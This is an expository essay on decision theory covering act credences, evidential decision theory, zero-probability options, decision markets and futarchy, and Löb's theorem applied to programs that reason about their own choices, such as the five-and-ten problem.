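For the student, studying is worth 9 and the party 5. If someone offers her the first ticket on "I go to the party", the net gain of 5 raises the party's value to 10, so she buys the ticket and goes. The second ticket has a net gain of 2, which raises the party's value only to 7, so she refuses the ticket and studies, although both tickets have the same odds.

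Levi's argument also uses bets, but it tries to show that act credences would always be extreme:

1. An agent can choose only among acts that her firm beliefs leave open. (This is Levi's version of the weak thesis.)
2. Suppose that the student has credences about her acts, and that they set the prices at which she will bet on them.
3. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she studies. She can now study or party, with or without the ticket. At any price up to 10, buying the ticket and studying is worth at least 9, and none of the other combinations is worth more than 9.
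4. So she will pay the full 10 for the ticket. By the supposition, her credence that she will study is therefore 1.
5. She is then certain that she won't party, so by the first premise partying is not something she can choose. In general, an agent's only options would be the ones that are rational to choose.
6. Principles of rational choice would then never rule out any of an agent's options. But they sometimes do, so the supposition is false.

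Levi allows that an agent can coherently have credences about her current options, as long as they don't determine how she bets or how she values those options. But he thinks such credences would be useless to her.

### Why betting prices may not measure credence

Rabinowicz objects to Spohn that betting on an act differs from deciding to perform it. The student should buy the first ticket only if she is sure she will then go to the party. If she is sure because she knows she will do whatever is rational, she has predicted her own choice with certainty, which the weak thesis rules out. One could argue more cautiously that the offer of a ticket makes her more likely to go, so her response to it can't reveal her earlier credence. But this applies equally to a bet made on Monday about Friday's choice, and Levi accepts that people can have credences about their future choices.

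Rabinowicz compares Levi's student to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he would not accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Similarly, the student may be willing to buy the ticket for 10 and study, but unwilling to pay 10 for the ticket considered by itself. Levi replies that the student controls the combination of buying and studying, so she has no reason to doubt that she will study if she chooses it.

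Levi seems right about the choice he describes, but that weakens his argument. If the student can make sure she wins the bet by studying, the price she would pay for it depends on her preference for studying, so it can't measure how likely she thought she was to study. This is a good reason to reject the link between credences and betting prices, on which Spohn's argument also depends. Hájek's example involves no choice between options. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would probably lie awake if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, so this bet can't measure the credence he had beforehand.

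Rabinowicz describes a way to measure, in principle, an agent's credence that she will perform an act. The student agrees on a price for a ticket that pays 10 if she studies, without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If she has no idea which, the agreement gives her no extra reason either to study or not to. Suppose her credence that she will study is 0.5. At a price of 6 she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy, and at 4 she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell. She expects no loss either way only at 5. The method assumes that she judges the agreement by whichever role is worse for her, and Rabinowicz concedes that people are rarely so uncertain about what they will have to do.

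Hájek also rejects two other steps in Levi's argument. An agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, and even if she is, she may still have to work out which option is rational. And being certain that one won't do something doesn't remove the ability to do it. Hájek may be certain that he won't drink petrol with his dinner, but he is still able to. He adds that people do compare the probabilities of their options while deliberating. Someone choosing a wine can judge that he is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. This is hard to deny, because he can't do the second without doing the first.

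### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce thinks that act credences are an essential part of deliberation. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out the model he proposed in 2002. As studying looks better to the student, she becomes more confident that she will decide to study, and she has made her decision when she is certain of it. Becoming more confident of something because one likes it would usually be wishful thinking, but a belief about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling. If the student's growing confidence makes the decision more likely, it also gives her evidence that she will make it, so she can set aside earlier evidence about what she usually does.

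Joyce agrees with his opponents that "I will probably do it, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. He thinks act credences help to explain how a choice comes about but don't help to justify it.

Liu and Price argue that the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is largely verbal. They compare Joyce with Ramsey, whose 1929 paper contains both his test for conditionals and a distinction between finding out whether something is true and making it true. For Ramsey, a choosing agent forms an intention, which then gives her grounds for a belief about what she will do. Joyce counts forming the intention as forming a belief. On both accounts, the agent does not decide by weighing evidence about what she is likely to do.

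*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) explains this with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask a man whether he believes it is raining, he will normally think about the weather rather than about himself. In the same way, a hotel guest asked whether he will have toast thinks about whether to have it. If the owner then asks whether he expects to order toast, the guest can only treat this as the same question. An app on his phone could estimate the answer from his past breakfasts, but the app would not be making the choice. Whether the guest and his phone together have a credence about his order depends on what counts as part of the agent.

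Liu and Price also answer Hájek's objection that the strong thesis makes credences vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer, and she is now thinking over new evidence. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure. Any agent that takes time to update its beliefs will have gaps like this. The comparison makes the gaps less strange, but the student, unlike Marple, may start deliberating without learning anything new.

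Whether an act credence is a belief or a half-formed intention matters little for EDT. Calculating a conditional probability as a ratio requires a number that obeys the probability axioms together with the agent's other credences, and a belief or an intention could provide that number.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, accepts that Hájek undermines many of the arguments for the strong thesis, but she thinks he overlooks what makes the thesis attractive. She finds his examples, such as choosing a wine, too easy. She takes a harder one from Berislav Marušić, in which someone is thinking of training for a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If this person expects to give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, but if she expects to succeed, she is going against her evidence.

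Vavova compares a runner who might give up with one who never gives up but has only a 30% chance of winning the lottery place she needs. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But Vavova thinks the first runner would be mistaken to treat her prospects as the second does, because whether she gives up is up to her. The statistics still matter. For example, a smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit is likely to plan badly. Vavova doesn't settle how the difference between the runners should affect a person's credences. She suggests that the first runner might need to be more confident of success than the statistics imply, or less sure that the statistical estimate is correct.

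An evidential agent can treat resolving to run the marathon as her present act and running it as a possible outcome. She then needs a credence that she will run given that she resolves to. The strong thesis allows this credence because running depends on her later choices. If 30% is the right figure, she can use it and still find that resolving is her best option. Vavova could object that this treats giving up as something that happens to the runner instead of something she does. That is a reasonable complaint about the runner's attitude to herself, but it doesn't make the calculation incoherent.

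### Why act credences have no weight in the ranking

Spohn's other argument for the strong thesis is that act credences have no role in decisions. An agent chooses the option she likes best, however likely she is to choose it, so neither her choices nor her preferences would reveal her act credences. Hájek replies that Jeffrey's formula does give them a role, because the ratio contains P(A). There is some truth in both claims. EDT as Jeffrey wrote it needs P(A) to define the ratio, but P(A) then cancels out:

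P(A and S) / P(A) = [P(A) × P(S|A)] / P(A) = P(S|A)

Suppose that the student's credence that she will study falls from 0.7 to 0.01, while her probabilities of passing given each act stay the same:

| | 70% likely to study | 1% likely to study |
|---|---|---|
| Credence: study and pass | 0.63 | 0.009 |
| Credence: study and fail | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Credence: party and pass | 0.09 | 0.297 |
| Credence: party and fail | 0.21 | 0.693 |
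| Overall credence in passing | 0.72 | 0.306 |
| Value of her situation before she decides | 7.8 | 5.04 |
| V(study) | 9 | 9 |
| V(party) | 5 | 5 |

Her credence in passing and the value of her situation both fall sharply, but the values of the two acts don't change. EDT therefore never recommends an act on the grounds that the agent is likely to perform it, and it ranks the acts the same way whatever credences she gives them, as long as each is above zero.

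A change like this also creates no problem for Stalnaker's thesis. Suppose the student has a credence of 0.9 in a fixed proposition, "if I study, I pass", which, if she studies, is true exactly when she passes. As before, the thesis makes this proposition independent of whether she studies, so her credence in it stays at 0.9 however likely she thinks she is to study, as long as that likelihood is above zero. Lewis's proof requires her to learn something about whether she will pass, so the conflict he found doesn't arise when only her act credences change.

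### When the conditional probabilities change too

All this assumes that P(S|A) stays fixed, but whatever changes the agent's credence that she will do A may also be evidence about S. If she learns E, her new probability of S given A is P(S|A and E), which equals P(S|A) only if S and E are independent given A.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) uses his own version of Mary's problem to show how the assumption can fail. In a certain population, 30% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't. An agent from this population starts with a credence of 0.28 that she will shoot, and 0.75 that she has the lesion given that she does. As before, a hit is worth 10 and a miss −10, so V(shoot) is −5.

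As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will shoot. Joyce describes two ways in which this could affect her other credences:

- In "free" updating, she keeps her credence in the lesion given each act. She still thinks it 75% likely that she has the lesion given that she shoots, so V(shoot) stays at −5.
- In "constrained" updating, she keeps the 70% and 10% figures, because she thinks the lesion influences what she does. Her growing inclination to shoot is then evidence that she has it. When her credence that she will shoot reaches 0.4, her credence in the lesion given that she shoots is 0.875, and V(shoot) has fallen to −7.5.

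Not shooting is worth 0, so under EDT she should not shoot in either case. If not shooting were worth −6, the same constrained change would turn shooting from the better option into the worse one. Joyce thinks constrained updating fits this case better, but he has no general argument against free updating.

Learning about one's own motives can have a much larger effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor relies entirely on people's inclinations, and that the agent notices that she is inclined to take both boxes. The opaque box is then almost certainly empty, whichever choice she now makes. If the probability of the million is 1% for both acts,

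V(one box) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so EDT now recommends taking both boxes. The philosopher Ellery Eells used a similar argument in 1984 to show that deliberation could bring an evidential agent's values into line with causal ones. In this example, the argument works only if the agent can notice whatever the predictor detects. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents can create evidence about their acts that outweighs any earlier correlation with states of the world, though he still considers Newcomb's problem a counterexample to EDT.

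### Evidential decision theory without act credences

Even if the strong thesis is correct, an evidential agent could use primitive conditional credences, which are not defined as ratios. The student could then have her conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.3, and rank studying above the party, without having any credence about whether she will study. Ramsey had already said that a degree of belief in q given p was "evidently possible to have without a definite degree of belief in p".

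Spohn favours a model of this kind, taken from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which each act has its own probabilities for the possible consequences. Levi also accepts such theories, and notes that they give acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's theory does. Hájek rejects the strong thesis but also prefers primitive conditional probabilities. So both sides can accept the evidential ranking of acts.

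But the agent would lose other parts of Jeffrey's theory. The student could no longer assign passing its value of 10.5, because that value depends on the probability that she studied given that she passes. She also could not value her situation before she decides. If she had a third option, such as a walk, she could not value "I study or go for a walk". Bradley's formula for the value of a conditional multiplies by P(A), here the probability that she studies, so she could not value "if I study, I pass". She could still value a plan such as "if there is no train, I take a taxi", because its conditions are about what she observes, not what she chooses.

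Jeffrey's way of measuring credences would also have to change. He derived them from an agent's preferences among propositions, including propositions about her own acts. Rabinowicz points out that the conditions on these preferences would have to be weaker to allow for an agent who lacks credences about her own acts. Jeffrey later accepted that an agent might assign probabilities to some propositions and not to others.

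Even then, the agent might acquire act credences indirectly. Rabinowicz shows that P(S|A), P(S|not A), P(A|S) and P(A|not S) are usually enough to determine P(A). For the student, three of the four are enough. If she also thinks it 75% likely that she studied given that she passes, or 12.5% likely that she studied given that she fails, her credence that she will study must be 0.5. To avoid having an act credence, she must leave both of these probabilities undefined. She can still rank the acts, because EDT uses only the probabilities of passing and failing given each act.

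## Options that have probability zero

The student's act credences drop out of her evaluations only while they are above zero. Suppose she decides to study and becomes certain that she will. Her credence in "I party" falls to zero, and so does her credence in "I party and pass". Her probability of passing given that she parties is then 0/0, so V(party) is undefined.

She chose to study because 9 is more than 5, but she can no longer get the 5 from her credences. A person can rely on remembering the earlier comparison. And if Levi is right that nobody is certain of her choice while she is still deliberating, she has both values when she needs them. But an agent that is certain from the start has no earlier comparison to remember. It gives B probability zero because it will reject B, and it should reject B because B is worse, but it has no value for B. It can't ignore B just because B won't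 happen, since EDT gives it no reason to avoid B without a value for B.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent in this position. It is a deterministic program in a deterministic environment, so it will perform exactly one act. If it has a sufficiently accurate model of the environment, including itself, the model gives every other act probability zero. The agent can then evaluate only the act it is going to perform. Soares and Fallenstein mention making the agent artificially uncertain about what it will do, but they find this unsatisfactory.

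The triviality results are a separate problem from options with probability zero. Lewis's proof applies to the student when she is evenly undecided and every combination of act and result has a positive probability. Stalnaker's thesis doesn't cover antecedents of probability zero. An agent that avoids Lewis's proof by having no credences in conditionals still has no value for an act that it is certain not to perform.

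Philosophers use the term regularity for the requirement that anything that could be true get a credence above zero. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, points out that this requirement conflicts with conditioning. For example, an agent that conditions on its own decision gives every other option a credence of zero. Hájek also proves that ordinary probabilities can't give a positive value to every possibility when there are uncountably many, such as the points on a line where a dart could land.

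### Making every conditional probability 1

A convention from logic would define P(C|B) as 1 for every C whenever B has probability zero. Van Fraassen's sequences of worlds and the material conditional both give "if B, C" probability 1 in that case.

For a student who is certain that she will study, this makes her certain to pass and certain to fail if she goes to the party:

V(party) = 1 × 12 + 1 × 2 = 14

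This is higher than the 9 for studying, so she decides to party instead. Once she is certain that she will party, V(party) is 5 again, but V(study) is now 10 + 0 = 10, so she switches back to studying.

The figure of 14 also depends on how she happens to describe the results. If she divides passing into "pass with a good grade" and "just pass", each worth 12, V(party) rises to 26. If she instead subtracts 20 from every value, which shouldn't affect any choice, partying gets −8 − 18 = −26 and studying gets −11. The convention is harmless in logic, but an agent can't use it to compare acts.

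### Conditional probabilities that are not ratios

De Finetti, the philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi treated conditional probability as the basic notion, so that it can have a value even when the condition has probability zero. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three axioms for such a system:

- P(A|A) = 1.
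- If C and D can't both be true, P(C or D | A) = P(C|A) + P(D|A).
- If V entails X and X entails U, P(V|U) = P(V|X) × P(X|U).

The axioms rule out the convention above, because the probabilities of passing and failing given "I party" must add up to 1. The third axiom replaces the ratio formula and agrees with it wherever the condition has positive probability, so Lewis's proof still applies to these systems.

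Hájek gives good reasons to believe that such conditional probabilities exist. Given that the dart lands on a particular point, it is certain to land there, even if the probability of this was zero. A fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads given that you toss it, whether or not the chance that you will toss it is defined. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result given that physicists make a particular measurement, but not the probability that they will decide to make it.

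So V(B) can be defined. The trouble is that the agent's unconditional credences don't determine what it is. If the student is certain that she won't party, the third axiom requires only that

0 = P(pass | party) × 0

which is true whatever her probability of passing is. Halpern suggests thinking of an agent with a list of hypotheses. It uses the main one until something happens that this hypothesis had given probability zero, and then turns to the next on the list. The student's main hypothesis is that she studies. Her backup might be that she goes to the party and has a 30% chance of passing, which makes V(party) 5. It might also be that she goes and hears from a friend what is in the exam, which gives her a 95% chance and makes V(party) 11.5. She has the same unconditional credences in both cases, but with the second backup she should go to the party.

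An example that Soares and Fallenstein use against EDT shows how much can depend on the backup. An artificial agent trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends it a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The message explains all this. An evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. So it pays. The researcher can foresee this, so she writes whenever there is no scandal. On average the agent loses

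0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million

whereas an agent that always refused would lose only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million.

If the agent has received the message and knows that it will pay, it is certain that there is no scandal, and refusing has probability zero. To suppose that it refuses, it has to give up something else it is certain of. If it still believes that the researcher is never wrong, it must suppose that there is a scandal, and refusing costs 150 million. If it still believes that there is no scandal, it must suppose that the researcher made a mistake, and refusing costs nothing. Both ways of supposing obey the axioms and fit the same unconditional credences, but only the first supports paying.

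### Trembles

Game theorists often have to ask what would follow a move that a player is certain not to make. One method is to give every move a tiny positive probability, called a tremble, and let the trembles shrink to zero. The ratio formula is defined as long as the trembles are positive, and its limit could serve as the value of the act.

The limit depends on how the act would come about. Suppose an agent might do B in two ways, deliberately, which is worth +10, or through a fault in its machinery, which is worth −10. If the probabilities are ε and ε², then

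V(B) = (10ε − 10ε²) / (ε + ε²) = 10 × (1 − ε) / (1 + ε)

which approaches 10 as ε approaches zero. If they are the other way round, V(B) approaches −10.

| Probability of B deliberately | Probability of B by a fault | V(B) when ε = 0.1 | V(B) when ε = 0.01 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| ε² | ε | −8.2 | −9.8 | −10 |
| ε | ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε | 3ε | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In all four rows, the probability of B goes to zero, so the agent ends up certain that it won't do B. We can get any limit between −10 and 10 by choosing other proportions.

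Suppose the alternative, A, is worth 5. An agent whose trembles are like those in the top row should do B, so it won't stay certain of A. An agent whose trembles are mostly faults will do A, which is consistent with its belief that it would do B only through a fault. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case in which an agent is almost certain to take the worse of its options and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best option, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best option may look worse than the one it is going to take. They conclude that undefined values are only part of the problem. Even when the value of B is defined, it can reflect whatever would make the agent do B rather than whether B is a good idea.

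Even if ε is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number, somebody still has to decide whether a fault gets ε or ε². Halpern proves that, with finitely many worlds, infinitesimal probabilities and ordered lists of probability functions are equivalent ways to rank bets. So trembles need the same extra information as the student's backup hypotheses.

A natural idea is to let a random device produce the trembles, so that doing B is no evidence about anything that came before it. This removes the worry about faults, but it can change what EDT recommends. Take an agent in Newcomb's problem that is certain to take one box, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If the agent could take both boxes only because of a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, the million would still be there with probability 0.99, and

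V(both) = 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

which is 1,000 more than V(one box). If it would take both because of a change of heart that the predictor can detect, V(both) is 11,000. With random trembles, then, an evidential agent behaves like a causal one in this problem. An evidentialist who thinks that the agent should take one box can't regard them as a neutral way of filling a gap.

### Counterfactuals for acts that will not happen

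Causal decision theory doesn't divide by P(B), so it still applies when P(B) is zero. Imaging on B works even if the agent does A in every world it considers possible, because each of those worlds still has a nearest world where B is true. An agent can also evaluate such options with causal models. In *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø 2026), an agent is uncertain which of several causal models is correct. Each model is a set of equations that determine some variables from others. To find out what an act would do, even one it will never perform, the agent replaces the equation for the variable it controls with a fixed value and works out the other variables.

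Their agent also has primitive conditional probabilities over the models. Its unconditional credences in the models govern what it does now, and the other conditional probabilities determine only what it will believe if it later observes something it had thought impossible. It uses the equations, rather than these conditional probabilities, to work out what B would lead to.

This solves the problem only if the agent has the right equations, or the right measure of nearness between worlds, and its credences about what will actually happen don't supply these. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both are going to cooperate and know it. An intervention on the left agent's act alone leaves the other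 agent cooperating, so the left agent would get 3 by defecting and should defect. But the agents run the same program, so it is logically impossible for them to act differently. If supposing that the left agent defects changes both acts, it would get only 1 by defecting and should cooperate. Both answers are consistent with the agent's beliefs about what will happen.

Soares and Fallenstein favour cooperation here, and conclude that choosing well requires a theory of counterfactuals that did not yet exist. They also doubt that an accurate model of the world would contain a single variable for "the agent's act", because the act arises from many transistors. Someone has to decide where to draw the boundary around the act, and that decision can matter. For example, if the agent might overheat, a model with one simple variable for the act might leave out the side effects of an act that takes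 more computation. Counterfactuals therefore need support from physics, logic or earlier experience, but these problems are not a reason to do without them.

### Bets that are always called off

An agent can't rely on experience to correct a bad value for B, because experience tests a conditional probability only when the condition is true. Suppose the student is certain to study and wrongly thinks she would have only a 5% chance of passing if she partied. She can take any bet on whether she passes that is called off unless she goes to the party, and she will always get her stake back, so her mistake never costs her money.

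The error lasts only if she underrates the party, because she then stays at home and learns nothing about it. If she overrated it enough, she would go, and would then find out how she did in the exam.

Halpern and colleagues call a situation like this a steady state. The agent does what is best by its own beliefs, and what it observes fits those beliefs, so it has no reason to change its beliefs or its behavior. They imagine a tribe that has performed a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun won't rise otherwise, and the sun has always risen. They contrast this with the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed snakes for the money, many escaped, and the number of cobras went up. The governor discovered his mistake because it was about the act he chose, whereas the tribe never skips the ritual and so never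 sees that the sun would rise anyway.

### What decision markets can elicit

The same difficulty arises when a decision maker pays other people for forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. For each available act, traders bet on what will happen if the decision maker chooses it. The decision maker then picks the act with the best forecast, and bets on the other acts are void.

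*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward lying. A company wants to invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a probability of 2/3 and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays her according to how much she improves the forecast for the investment it makes. If she is honest, the company chooses wind, so her correction to the solar forecast is void and she earns nothing. If she also says that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and under a standard scoring rule she expects to earn 2/9 of a unit for her correction.

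Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule solves this problem in a market if the decision maker always picks the act with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* to every rule that can leave an act with probability zero. They proved that a strictly proper payment scheme exists if and only if the decision rule gives every act a positive probability, whatever the market forecasts. Under a strictly proper scheme, an expert always expects to earn more by reporting exactly what she believes than by reporting anything else.

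One half of the proof is short:

1. Suppose that for some final forecast the decision rule gives the act B probability zero.
2. Take two experts who agree about every other act but disagree about what B would lead to.
3. Since B won't happen, their disagreement doesn't affect what either of them expects to earn from any given report.
4. So the same reports are best for both experts. But an honest report would be different for each, so honesty can't be the only best policy for both.

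For the other half, suppose that the decision maker picks each act *a* at random with some probability d(a) above zero. She can then divide the score for the chosen act by d(a). An expert's expected payment is

sum over a of d(a) × (1/d(a)) × expected score for a = sum over a of expected score for a

so the expert gains as much on average from an accurate forecast about an unlikely act as about a likely one. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If he might grade any question, and gives more weight to the ones he was less likely to pick, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

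This honesty requires the decision maker to sometimes choose an act that she believes is worse. She can make such choices as rare as she likes, but the score for an act chosen with probability 0.001 is multiplied by 1,000. Chen and colleagues show that her worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities make the experts' rewards highly variable.

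There are ways around the theorem, but they don't help an agent that is certain of its own choice. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the forecasters all report at once, so none of them knows which decision will result. Each therefore has a reason to be honest about every option, even if the reports fully determine the decision. This incentive depends on the forecaster's own uncertainty about the decision, which the certain agent lacks.

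Another option is to ask a single expert which act is best and pay her more the better that act turns out. Chen and colleagues show that this can make an honest recommendation her best policy without any randomness. But the decision maker learns little about the acts the expert rejects. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2020 that when reports determine the decision, the expert can be given a reason to be truthful only about the expected utility of the act she recommends.

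### The dispute over futarchy

Futarchy, Hanson's name for government by decision markets, was the subject of a 2025 dispute about called-off bets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines markets on two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Bets on the other coin are called off.

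Coin A is the better choice on this information, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, and he will collect $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, and he will get his money back. He is therefore unlikely to lose money even if he pays 90 cents. Bolton Bailey ran an experiment with these coins and revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, although they knew the odds.

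Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this if a market is void whenever its final price is too low. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when the market goes ahead, and disagree only about how the coin would land if someone flipped it despite a low price. Every contract is then worth the same to both, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement. The argument resembles that of Chen and colleagues, because the flip has probability zero at those low prices.

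One reader replied that the distortion mainly affects options that are unlikely to win. Suppose there is a 1% chance that tests will show amputation to be the best treatment for a cancer patient. Traders can safely bid up amputation before the tests, because in the other 99% of cases the hospital won't amputate and they will get their money back. The price then reflects how well amputation works in the rare cases where the hospital would choose it, much as the value of B above reflected the way the agent would come to do it. If amputation seemed likely to win, traders would sell, so the reader thinks the market might still rank the best treatment first. This is a fair point about the coins, but it isn't a general defence, because the expert in the solar and wind example changes which option wins.

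In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in the coin examples are badly biased. He traces the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. To avoid it, he would let people with inside information trade and announce the timing of decisions just before making them. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is more pessimistic, and argues that no system of payouts can both reward traders for knowing what a policy would cause and let the government act on what they know.

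Hanson's timing rules deal with information that arrives late. They don't create feedback about an option that everyone is certain the government will reject, since every bet on it is still void. Random decisions would create that feedback. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that the government occasionally fail to carry out a change it was going to make, which is less harmful than occasionally making a change it had rejected. But this tests only what happens without the change, so a policy the market has rejected still has probability zero.

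## Programs that reason logically about their own choice

The agent that Soares and Fallenstein described was certain of its own choice because it had an accurate model of itself. A program that knows its source code can reach that certainty by proof. It can also try to prove statements such as "if I do B, I get 5" and use them in place of the conditional probabilities it lacks when P(B) is zero. But the "if" of mathematical logic is the material conditional, so every such statement about an act the program won't perform is true. The program's choice therefore depends on which of these statements it can prove beforehand, and Löb's theorem often determines which ones it can.

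### Löb's theorem

The German logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It concerns systems of axioms that can express facts about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In the form that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses, it holds for any sentence S:

If PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S.

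By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S" only for sentences S that it can already prove, even though its proofs are reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when S is a contradiction, this result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and add "not S" to the axioms. The larger system can then prove that PA does not prove S. This is equivalent to "not S" being consistent with PA, so the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "not S" contradicts PA, which means that PA proves S.

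Löb's theorem has a use in game theory. FairBot, a program for playing the prisoner's dilemma, reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Suppose it plays against a copy of itself, and let S be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If PA proves S, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so S is true. PA can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, and both programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* credits this result to Barász, Christiano and four colleagues, and adds that it also holds for programs that search for proofs only up to some limit, if the limit is high enough.

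The same reasoning can also lead to a bad result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a program does not change which of its proof searches succeed. By this symmetry, two programs will both defect if each is written to cooperate unless it can prove that the other will defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

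### The five-and-ten problem

A program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it gets whichever it takes. It knows its own source code and follows this rule:

If I can prove "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", I take the 5. Otherwise I take the 10.

The rule seems harmless, because the program gives up the 10 only if it has a proof that the 10 is worthless. Let S be the sentence in quotation marks.

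1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Then the program finds the proof and takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" has a false antecedent and is true as a material conditional.
5. So if PA proves S, S is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, because they depend only on the program's code.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The program therefore takes the 5 without believing anything false. It can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10". This doesn't contradict "if I take the 10, I get 0", because together the two statements imply only that the program won't take the 10. Researchers call the second statement a spurious counterfactual. It is true only because the program doesn't take the 10, but the program uses it as though it described what taking the 10 would lead to.

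A better program would collect every proof of the form "if I do this, I get that" and choose the act with the highest proven payoff. It would find the proof that taking the 10 yields 10, and so take the 10. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a program of this type and notes that it is hard to mislead with spurious proofs. But the program has to prove what its acts lead to, and in a complicated world an agent usually can't do that in time and has to estimate instead.

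### Credences about mathematics

Ordinary credences can't provide the estimates. The probability axioms require an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, including the output of any program whose code and input it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes reasoners that can be uncertain about these logical consequences and improve over time.

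Logical induction treats credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents is a credence of 0.5. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit with a strategy that can be computed reasonably quickly.

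Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can run such a market. Each day it finds prices at which the traders it has considered so far, taken together, don't want to trade. The traders' orders must change smoothly with the prices, because otherwise there might be no such prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would want to trade at every price. If the trader instead shifted gradually from buying to selling near 50 cents, there would be a price at which it wanted to do neither.

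The market's prices reflect patterns long before there are proofs. If nobody can quickly predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents until there is a proof either way. Conditional probabilities are again ratios, and conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor, so logical inductors meet the closure premise in Lewis's proof.

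But the guarantees are weak for conditions that are false. In 1993, a mathematician could still say sensibly what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but once a proof existed, anything followed from its being false. *Logical Induction* offers no guarantee that a market's probabilities conditional on a refutable sentence will be reasonable, since the price of that sentence falls to zero. If a deterministic program will take the 5, "I take the 10" is a refutable sentence.

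### A trader that never has to pay

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses a logical inductor to choose. It takes whichever bill has the higher expected payoff, given that it takes that bill. Ideally, it would learn to take the 10.

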